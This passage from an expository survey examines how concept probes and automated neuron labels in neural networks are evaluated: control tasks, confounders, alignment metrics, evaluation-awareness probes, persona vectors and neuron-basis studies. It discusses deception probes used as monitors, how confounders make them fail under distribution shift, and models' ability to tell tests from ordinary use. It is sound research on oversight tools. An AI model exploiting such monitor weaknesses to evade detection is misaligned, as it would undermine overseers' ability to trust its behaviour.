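In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each, and every probe classified all its training pictures correctly. When a probe fits this well, many different directions separate the two classes. The loss has no minimum that would determine the direction, because doubling the weights w and bias b always moves every probability closer to its label. The direction therefore depends on the training algorithm.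 Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, another common algorithm, can end up with quite different weights.

Researchers often add a penalty on large weights when training a probe. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) does this for a language-model probe with 8,192 inputs and far fewer samples, fixing the penalty's strength in advance to prevent degenerate separation. The penalty makes the solution unique, but like the preference for "green" over "grue", it comes from the researcher, not the examples.

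Testing a probe on held-out pictures guards against overfitting. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will get about half of these pictures right, so 81 per cent accuracy means that the probe is using something in the activations that correlates with the label.

### Random labels as a yardstick

A probe can pass a held-out test by memorising if the same items appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" was assigned tag 17, it had tag 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

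A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's *selectivity*. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real task but 92.8 per cent on the random one, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The two measures can also rank ELMo's layers differently. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

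*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's score on random labels is not necessarily due to the probe alone. The activations carry information about which word is present, and the word determines its random label. The paper's own prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggest otherwise.

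Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares real word categories with random sets of tokens matched for frequency, length, capitalisation and other shallow properties.

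These controls catch only the shortcuts that their designers thought of. If most horse pictures show a pasture, a probe can use information about pasture in the network's activations to identify horse pictures, including held-out ones. Shuffling all the labels would break their link to pastures as well as to horses, so the probe would still look selective.

### Horse probes trained without horses

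Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can perform by relying on such confounders. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and pictures from the Broden dataset, in which people have outlined the objects. The 148 concepts were objects such as buildings, dogs and cars that appear in at least 150 pictures and fill at least 1 per cent of the image.

For each concept, the team first trained an ordinary probe on 50 positives and 50 negatives. They then ran this probe on more pictures without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. For "horse", these would be 50 pictures without a horse that the probe classified as horse pictures. The team trained a second probe with these false positives as its positives and the original 50 negatives. They tested both probes on the same held-out set of 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without.

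The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent and the false-positive probes 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The false-positive probes were trained without any examples of their concept, yet their margin over chance was about three quarters of the ordinary probes' margin. The two directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

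The similarity between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence than the accuracy. The first probe was used to select the pictures that trained the second, and both probes used the same negatives, so their directions would overlap somewhat whatever the first had learned. Neither the sink probe nor the toilet probe was used to select the other's training pictures.

Not everything the two probes share is clearly a mistake, either. The paper calls a feature spurious if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it, which covers very different cases. The false positives for "building" suggest that the probe responds to sky, and those for "car" suggest roads and buildings, which are not parts of a car. Those for "dog" suggest features of living animals. A probe that responds to fur and legs is less wrong than one that responds to sky, even though neither fur nor legs are enough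 to make something a dog.

The team also tested whether moving the activations slightly along the "dog" direction would raise the network's score for each of its 1,000 output classes. It did so about 70 per cent of the time for dog breeds, but for most other classes the figure was close to the 50 per cent expected of an irrelevant direction. The probe had therefore learned something connected with dogs in particular. But we still cannot tell how much of the probe's 81 per cent score comes from dogs and how much from things that tend to appear with them.

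### Measuring alignment

The team proposes three kinds of measure for *concept alignment*, the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept. *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that lack the concept, so a horse might appear in a kitchen. The *segmentation score* is the share of positive contributions to the probe's output that comes from inside the object's outline. *Augmentation robustness* is high if the output barely changes when the picture is flipped, loses its colour, or has noise added or its background replaced.

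The table compares ordinary probes with segmentation probes, which learn to predict where the object is in the picture. The pooled versions give a property the same weight wherever it appears in the picture.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
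| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The ordinary probe does little better than guessing when the backgrounds are new. Pasting an object into a strange scene may also disrupt the network's processing in ways unrelated to the probe. But the segmentation probe's score fell by only 0.04 on the same kind of picture, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary probe, so reliance on the background probably explains much of the ordinary probe's drop. The ordinary probe has much higher accuracy than the segmentation probe but lower hard accuracy.

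The robustness scores are less informative. They measure how far the change in activations from flipping an image or replacing its background points along the probe's direction, with higher scores for less alignment. All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction would score about 0.99, because almost any two unrelated directions in a 10,000-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents a horse, although a low score would still indicate a problem.

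The measures supplement accuracy with information that the labels did not contain. A picture of a horse still shows a horse when the background is replaced with a beach or the picture is flipped. These are general statements about which differences matter to the concept, so the researcher who supplies them is supplying a small part of its intension. They would be wrong for other concepts, since replacing the background can change whether a picture shows an outdoor scene, and flipping it changes whether the horse faces left. For deception, nobody has an outline that separates the deceptive part of an answer from its background.

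### Choosing the contrast

The researcher can also put such knowledge into the training data, mainly through the choice of negatives. The original method uses random pictures as negatives, and Schnoor and colleagues point out that the resulting vector can depend strongly on this "rather arbitrary" choice. A probe trained to separate striped fabrics from random photographs may respond to fabric instead of stripes. If the negatives are dotted and meshed fabrics, the probe can't separate the two classes by detecting fabric. Kim and colleagues proposed this variant in 2017 and called it relative concept activation vectors.

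With text, researchers can match positives and negatives one by one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ only in the word that makes one true and the other false. Subtracting the activations of one from those of the other cancels the effects of their shared subject and sentence form. The difference between stars and planets remains, but averaging over many pairs about different subjects dilutes it. Averaging would not remove a confounder present in all the pairs. For instance, "The Sun is a star" is also the more familiar sentence, and the true sentences could be more familiar throughout the sample.

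Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how much a probe depends on the contrast between its positive and negative examples. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. But test questions also differ from user messages in other ways, such as layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, to separate benchmark questions from user messages of similar length. The probe classified 98.8 per cent of the benchmark questions as evaluation, but also 94.5 per cent of user messages that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without the rigid layout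 had almost no effect, so the probe seems to have tracked layout.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as the conversational test prompts. This probe misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the reformatted user messages as evaluation and recognised all the held-out dialogue prompts. Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept. But all the user messages, whatever their format, came from ShareGPT, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise that collection. It classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test for harmful behaviour, as evaluation. Those prompts read like requests from malicious users, so whether they count as evaluation depends on whether the word refers to how a prompt reads or to why someone wrote it, which the labels did not specify.

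*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches its examples more closely, using 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task in the same style and at similar length. In each pair, one prompt appears to come from a user and the other refers to a test or benchmark. This rules out layout and topic as explanations, but the direction could still represent merely reading about tests rather than being tested.

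### Examples written from a description

In the methods so far, the researcher has a description of the concept in mind but doesn't write it down. A language model can also generate the examples from a written description. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in a model or steer the model towards them, does this for 500 concepts. It takes a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and uses GPT-4o-mini to answer various instructions in a way that brings in the concept. These answers are the positive examples. The negatives are ordinary answers to other instructions and are shared by all concepts. This gives 144 training examples per concept. The evaluation data also contain hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

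Linear probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.940. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, reached 0.914. Most of what the probes could detect was therefore visible in the choice of words. GPT-4o-mini naturally uses the vocabulary that goes with a concept when asked to bring that concept into a text.

The benchmark also tested the effect of adding each direction to the model's activations. An AI judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The probe's direction scored 0.098 overall and the difference of means scored 0.239, although the two methods were almost equal at detection (0.940 and 0.942). So two directions can rank the same examples about equally well and still have different effects on the model. Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that the activations contain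 some information, but not as evidence that the model uses it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which start from a description of a character trait. A language model uses the description to write five pairs of instructions that encourage or suppress the trait, 40 questions likely to bring it out, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The vector is its mean activation for the answers that show the trait minus its mean activation for the answers that don't. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses this procedure for ten traits, including "nervous" and "self-interested".

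The other 20 questions serve as a test. Another model uses the scoring guide to rate the answers out of 100. Adding twice the "nervous" vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8. Adding twice the "self-interested" vector raised the score for that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A large rise shows that the vector makes the model behave as described, but not that the vector represents only that trait. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors point in partly similar directions, perhaps because texts often portray anxious people as distracted.

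A correct definition can still yield poor training examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had language models write training conversations for three concepts from a definition and one contrasting pair. For "the reply follows the user's instruction", probes reached a mean AUROC of only 0.71 after training on 590 generated examples. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on conversations from the evaluation sets themselves. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the low score was due to the generated examples.

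The reason was coverage of the different ways a reply can fail to follow an instruction, such as refusing without cause, contradicting a document the user supplied, or embellishing a text it should have left alone. Within any one kind of case, a probe made half of its total improvement after about 11 generated examples. But a probe trained on one kind reached an AUROC of only 0.80 on generated examples of the other kinds, and 0.59 on real ones. Probes for "the situation is high-stakes" reached 0.98 and 0.87. Following an instruction can be defined in one line, but the cases that definition covers, like Wittgenstein's games, may have little in common that a linear probe can find. A lie-detection probe can fail similarly on a kind of lie missing from its training data.

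### What the probe inherits from the description

A probe trained on examples generated from a written definition is still defined extensionally, because the fitting procedure receives only activations and labels. Two teams with rival definitions of deception will get the same probe if a language model writes the same blatant lies for both. A team that gives one definition to two different language models may well get two different probes.

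A team can still use the description to classify cases that nobody has generated yet, which a longer list of examples would not let them do. They can therefore use it to look for the probe's mistakes, or to write pairs that separate the concept from a suspected confounder. This helps them choose a better sample and correct it later.

The fitted probe has its own intension, the rule that w·h + b must be positive. Together with the network, this rule classifies every input the network can accept. The written definition also classifies inputs, apart from borderline cases. The two are connected only through the labelled sample, and their agreement on all 144 training examples is almost no evidence that they will agree on the next one.

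## Text labels: descriptions scored by the inputs they cover

In automated labelling, researchers start with a neuron or an autoencoder unit and look for words that describe what it responds to, whereas in training a probe they start with examples of a concept and look for a direction that fits them. Anyone can read the resulting text label, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", and apply it to untested inputs.

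### From top activations to a description

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To label a neuron this way, researchers run the network on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate the neuron most. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of some test passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

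The method produces a description, but the score depends only on which inputs the description covers. Suppose a neuron has the activations below and two candidate labels.

| Word | Activation | "Days of the week" | "Words ending in -day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| birthday | 0 | 0 | 1 |

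On the first six words, both labels make the same predictions, so both have a correlation of 0.99 with the activations. Any formula that compares predictions with activations would score them equally on these words. Adding "birthday" leaves the score for "days of the week" at 0.99 and lowers the score for "words ending in -day" to 0.74.

Adding test words can't distinguish between labels that agree on every possible input, as "triangular" and "trilateral" do for closed figures. Their scores might still differ if the language model making the predictions applies one label more accurately than the other, but that difference would come from the model rather than the neuron.

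### A neuron that responds to pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost every published way of scoring a label is a function of two lists of numbers, a framework they call NeuronEval. The *activation vector* a holds the unit's activation on each input in a test set. The *concept vector* c holds the probability that the label applies to each input, such as the share of human raters who think it does. The label's wording can affect the score s(a, c) only through c, which records the label's extension on the test data.

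Several metrics turn both vectors into zeros and ones before comparing them. An activation becomes 1 if it is among the highest few per cent, for example, and an entry of c becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5. Let A be the number of inputs on which the unit is active, C the number to which the label applies, and M the number that meet both conditions. Then:

recall = M / A

precision = M / C

intersection over union (IoU) = M / (A + C − M)

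Precision and recall are defined here with the unit's activity as the target and the label as a prediction of it. Recall is the fraction of the unit's active inputs that the label covers, and precision is the fraction of the label's inputs that activate the unit. The two names would swap if the unit were treated as a detector for the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

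| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because recall doesn't count the three pictures on which the neuron is inactive. Precision is also the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the four candidates, only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. But "domesticated animal" covers the same three pictures, so it would also score 1 on all three metrics until someone added a picture of a cow.

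A very common check has the same weakness as recall. Researchers show people a neuron's most activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. The raters never see an input that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, so the label "a picture of something" would get full marks for any neuron in an image classifier.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues test which metrics can detect such mistakes by damaging correct labels. In the *missing labels test*, they take the concept vector that best describes a neuron and change each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the *extra labels test*, they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the concept covers about twice as many inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad.

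A good metric should give the damaged label a lower score in both cases. The team counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if more than 90 per cent of neurons showed such a drop in both tests, first with real units from vision and language models and then with simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. For some of the metrics, the table gives the share of real units on which each metric detected the damage.

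| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, half top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

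AUROC fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers those 10 and another 10 on which the neuron is silent. The label is wrong half the time it applies. With the active inputs as positives and the label as the score, AUROC is the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative, counting a tie as half. Each positive ties with the 10 extra inputs and ranks above every other negative, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.5 × 10/9,990, or about 0.9995. A perfect label would score 1, so the mistake lowers the score by less than the 0.001 that counts as a drop. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. When a unit was active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall could detect extra labels, but researchers train autoencoder units to be active on far fewer.

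Correlation also depends on how researchers choose the test inputs. It passed when they sampled inputs uniformly but failed when they drew half the sample from the neuron's highest activations, as Bills and colleagues had done. A sample dominated by high activations contains few inputs that could show a label is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a class. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 0. Correlation did best, with 0.88. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation with half top activations scored 0.66. These neurons have correct English labels because people trained them on labelled classes. A neuron in a middle layer may have no correct label that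 is only a few words long, and ranking the candidate labels with these metrics would not produce one.

### GPT-4's most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels from the OpenAI project on better-chosen inputs. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent by GPT-4's own assessment.

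Huang and colleagues tested labels as claims about which inputs a neuron fires on. They interpreted each label as the set of all strings that fit it, and approximated that infinite set with a finite one. For each label, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit, and put each into a sentence to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron did fire, and checked whether the label covered them. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on an instance of "Wednesday" but not on one of "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

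On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained information about the neurons. But the neurons did not fire on about a third of the sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels missed half of the cases in which the neurons fired.

A label can get a high score from GPT-4 despite mediocre coverage because the original score used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.05 per cent. Sampling from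 the strings that fit the label would reveal the mistake almost at once.

A label may also match a neuron's activity without showing what the neuron does in the model. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the labels by intervention. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ranked neurons by GPT-4's score for labels about a concept, such as numbers or verbs. They then swapped the activations of the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

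On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen ones. Neurons with labels about numbers had a larger effect than random ones. A third group had a far larger effect on every task. These neurons had high activations on the relevant words in the test inputs and low activations on the others. In the first layer, the fifth of neurons that best fit this pattern accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's labels were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

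Huang and colleagues also objected to the language of the labels. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could be read to mean that the neuron fires on question marks or that it doesn't. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, lasagne or both. The team had to settle such questions before testing the labels, and excluded sentences that remained ambiguous. Kripke's sceptic raised the same difficulty about "count", and here it affects the results, since two laboratories that read a label differently will compute different scores for the same neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, though it would be hard to write a program that decides whether a passage is about pizza, and the program would be even harder to read.

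### Inputs that fit the label but leave the unit silent

A label written from top activations is most likely to fail on inputs that the labelling model never saw. A label's *sensitivity* is the share of inputs fitting it that make the feature fire. In NeuronEval's terms this is precision, so the 0.64 that Huang and colleagues measured estimates the average sensitivity of GPT-4's best labels. Sensitivity matters a great deal for monitoring, because the inactivity of a feature labelled "deception" is evidence of honesty only if the feature usually fires when a model deceives.

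Sparse autoencoders can produce insensitive features through *feature absorption*. For example, suppose that at some layer every word beginning with s adds a direction u to the activations, and the word "short" also adds a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. An autoencoder could use one unit to write u and another to write v, with both active on "short". Alternatively, the second unit could write u + v, leaving the first inactive on that word. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has a lower training penalty because it uses fewer active units.

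A small change to its rule makes the unit for s do this. With w = u − v and b = 0, the value of w·h + b is 1 on an ordinary word beginning with s. On "short", where h = u + v, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the unit stays off. The unit's top activations might be "snake", "seven" and "silver", and a language model would sensibly label it "words beginning with s". Its actual rule is closer to "words beginning with s, except 'short'". Like "grue", it has an exception that nobody would guess from the examples, but here the training objective explains the exception. The first-letter units that Zhang and colleagues examined also made the opposite mistake, firing on inputs their labels didn't cover, such as "getBean".

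One remedy is to judge a label on all inputs, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check one label for one neuron against every picture in its dataset would cost about $600. Checking a random subset costs less, but most concepts are so rare that the subset may contain no examples. The paper's method therefore shows raters mainly pictures that strongly activate the neuron and that fit the label according to a low-compute image-and-text model. It then weights each answer to correct for the uneven sampling, which gives the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the pictures.

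Raters also make mistakes, and the team measured an error rate of 13 per cent for individual raters. If a concept appears in one picture in a thousand, a single rater viewing all thousand would wrongly report it in about 130, and these false reports would far outnumber the one real case. The team therefore starts from a low prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each rating. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

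In this comparison, on two vision models, weighted sums of concepts such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" scored highest, above the more fluent descriptions written by language models. A weighted sum can record that a neuron responds more to dogs than to cats, which raises its correlation score. But it doesn't identify what the neuron responds to in both animals, so it is little help in predicting how the neuron will react to a fox.

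Some researchers instead train a separate model to describe the activations from one input in a sentence, such as "the text is about a court case". The sentence describes a single internal state, not a unit across all the inputs that activate it, so it can't be scored directly by the inputs it covers. A researcher can compare the sentence with known facts about the input, but a model that recognised the topic and guessed the rest might do well. The researcher could also test how accurately a second model rebuilds the activations from the sentence alone. That would measure how much information the sentence carries about the activations, but two models trained together could come to use words in unusual senses.

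### "One main job"

For several years, poor labels were a reason to use autoencoder units instead of neurons. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as autoencoder units are. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative activation, and each sign is a pole. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

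These percentages also depend on the minimum activation that counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations will label it "the *Titanic*", but covering the weaker ones requires a broader label or several labels. Cammarata accepts that the number changes with the threshold and with what one views as "one thing", and treats it as a rough indication.

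He argues that much of the remaining variety arises when the range of inputs a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to understand, but the first and last inputs have no obvious property in common. They are connected by overlapping similarities, like the games in Wittgenstein's example. Someone who had watched the training might say the neuron has one job, even though it might appear to have two from the inputs alone.

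Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the criterion more explicit in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They identify a neuron's jobs by its role in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They trace which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons use the result, then group activations with similar patterns into "modes". In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal importance than the others. This standard is based on procedure, so it can give a different count of jobs from one based on coverage. For example, two unrelated sets of texts form one mode if the network processes them similarly.

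A third criterion is what a neuron contributes to the output. Each neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to a running total that the layers share. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret these vectors with the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this technique as reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

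Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output has only one, which is to contribute "John". An automated description of its inputs doesn't mention the name, so a label can describe when a neuron fires and still omit what connects the cases. However, the program and the evangelist share only a name, so "John" is one concept if concepts are words, but two if they are the things words refer to.

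None of these findings contradicts the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the earlier researchers compared inputs, while the later ones compared the strongest inputs, the roles or the outputs. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Cammarata found that changing an image classifier's architecture made its last layer far easier to interpret, even though its size and training data stayed the same. But "90 per cent have one job" doesn't mean that 90 per cent have a short label that covers exactly the inputs that activate them. Counting modes also doesn't solve Fodor's disjunction problem, since a neuron that responds to two kinds of thing could represent one broad concept or respond by mistake to things outside a narrow one.

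Tigges and colleagues tested their labels on new text. An AI agent investigated each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge's predictions were correct 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This test catches some mistakes better than others. If a neuron fires only for Colorado but is labelled "American states", the judge will still score well, because random passages seldom mention any state. Testing the label on passages about Utah and Nevada would reveal the error.

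Their other tests are harder to pass with a label that is too broad. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values simulated from the description. For strong activations, this restored 73 per cent of the lost performance that a replacement could restore. Models that read the descriptions also wrote texts on which the neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Someone given the label "American states" might eventually find Colorado by trying all fifty, but would not find it from the label "sport". Success on this test shows that *some* texts fitting the description activate the neuron, but not how many others fail to.

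*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by Shone and Dunlap (2026) compares neurons chosen by description with detectors trained on examples. The researchers, or an AI agent, picked neurons for detecting harmful text by reading their top passages, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promote. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, a much better result than Huang and colleagues had with GPT-4's labels. Shone and Dunlap studied newer models, and their selection also used information about outputs, which the 2023 labels lacked.

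A short label for a neuron is also less useful if each prediction depends on very many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the part of the model they measured raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every label were correct, nobody could read 286,000 of them to learn why a model chose a word.

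The same post shows that a neuron can look selective because of the inputs it receives. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai grouped tokens by the similarity of their activations instead of using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for the model that Goodfire tested, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

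The choice of texts matters for the labels too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages might fail on any of these, and researchers want interpretability tools partly to anticipate what models will do in situations that those pages don't contain.

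## When the inputs change

Two rules can be coextensive on one dataset and diverge on another. A tool that passed every check on the first dataset can therefore fail on the second, even though neither the tool nor the network has changed.

Let c(x) be 1 if the concept applies to an input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) do the same for a confounder. A probe that has learned p in place of c outputs p(x) for every input, so it is right exactly when p(x) = c(x). On any dataset D:

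accuracy on D = share of the inputs x in D for which p(x) = c(x)

Suppose a team collects 500 lies and 500 honest answers from a model, and gets most of the lies by giving the model a character to play. Of these answers, 490 of the lies and 10 of the honest ones involve role-play. A probe that detects only role-play will classify 490 lies and 490 honest answers correctly, or 98 per cent, and will do about as well on held-out answers from the same collection. The team then tests the probe on 1,000 answers from ordinary use. Half of these are lies, but 300 of the lies and 200 of the honest answers involve role-play. The probe now classifies 300 lies and 300 honest answers correctly, or 60 per cent, although it detects role-play as well as before. A probe that detected lies with an error rate of 2 per cent would have scored 98 per cent on both collections.

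Few probes follow a confounder perfectly. If a probe's output differs from p on a fraction e of the new inputs, its accuracy differs from the agreement between p and c by at most e. The formula is only a rough guide when a probe responds to a mixture of the concept and several confounders.

For a yes-or-no score and two classes of equal size, the AUROC equals the accuracy, so in the example it also falls from 0.98 to 0.60. If p and c disagree on most of the new inputs, the AUROC drops below 0.5.

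### From complete agreement to none

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the agreement goes from 100 per cent to zero. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. Training a probe on ally trials to predict the true bit therefore uses the same data, and produces the same probe, as training it to predict the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. Jayabahu calls this situation "perfect aliasing".

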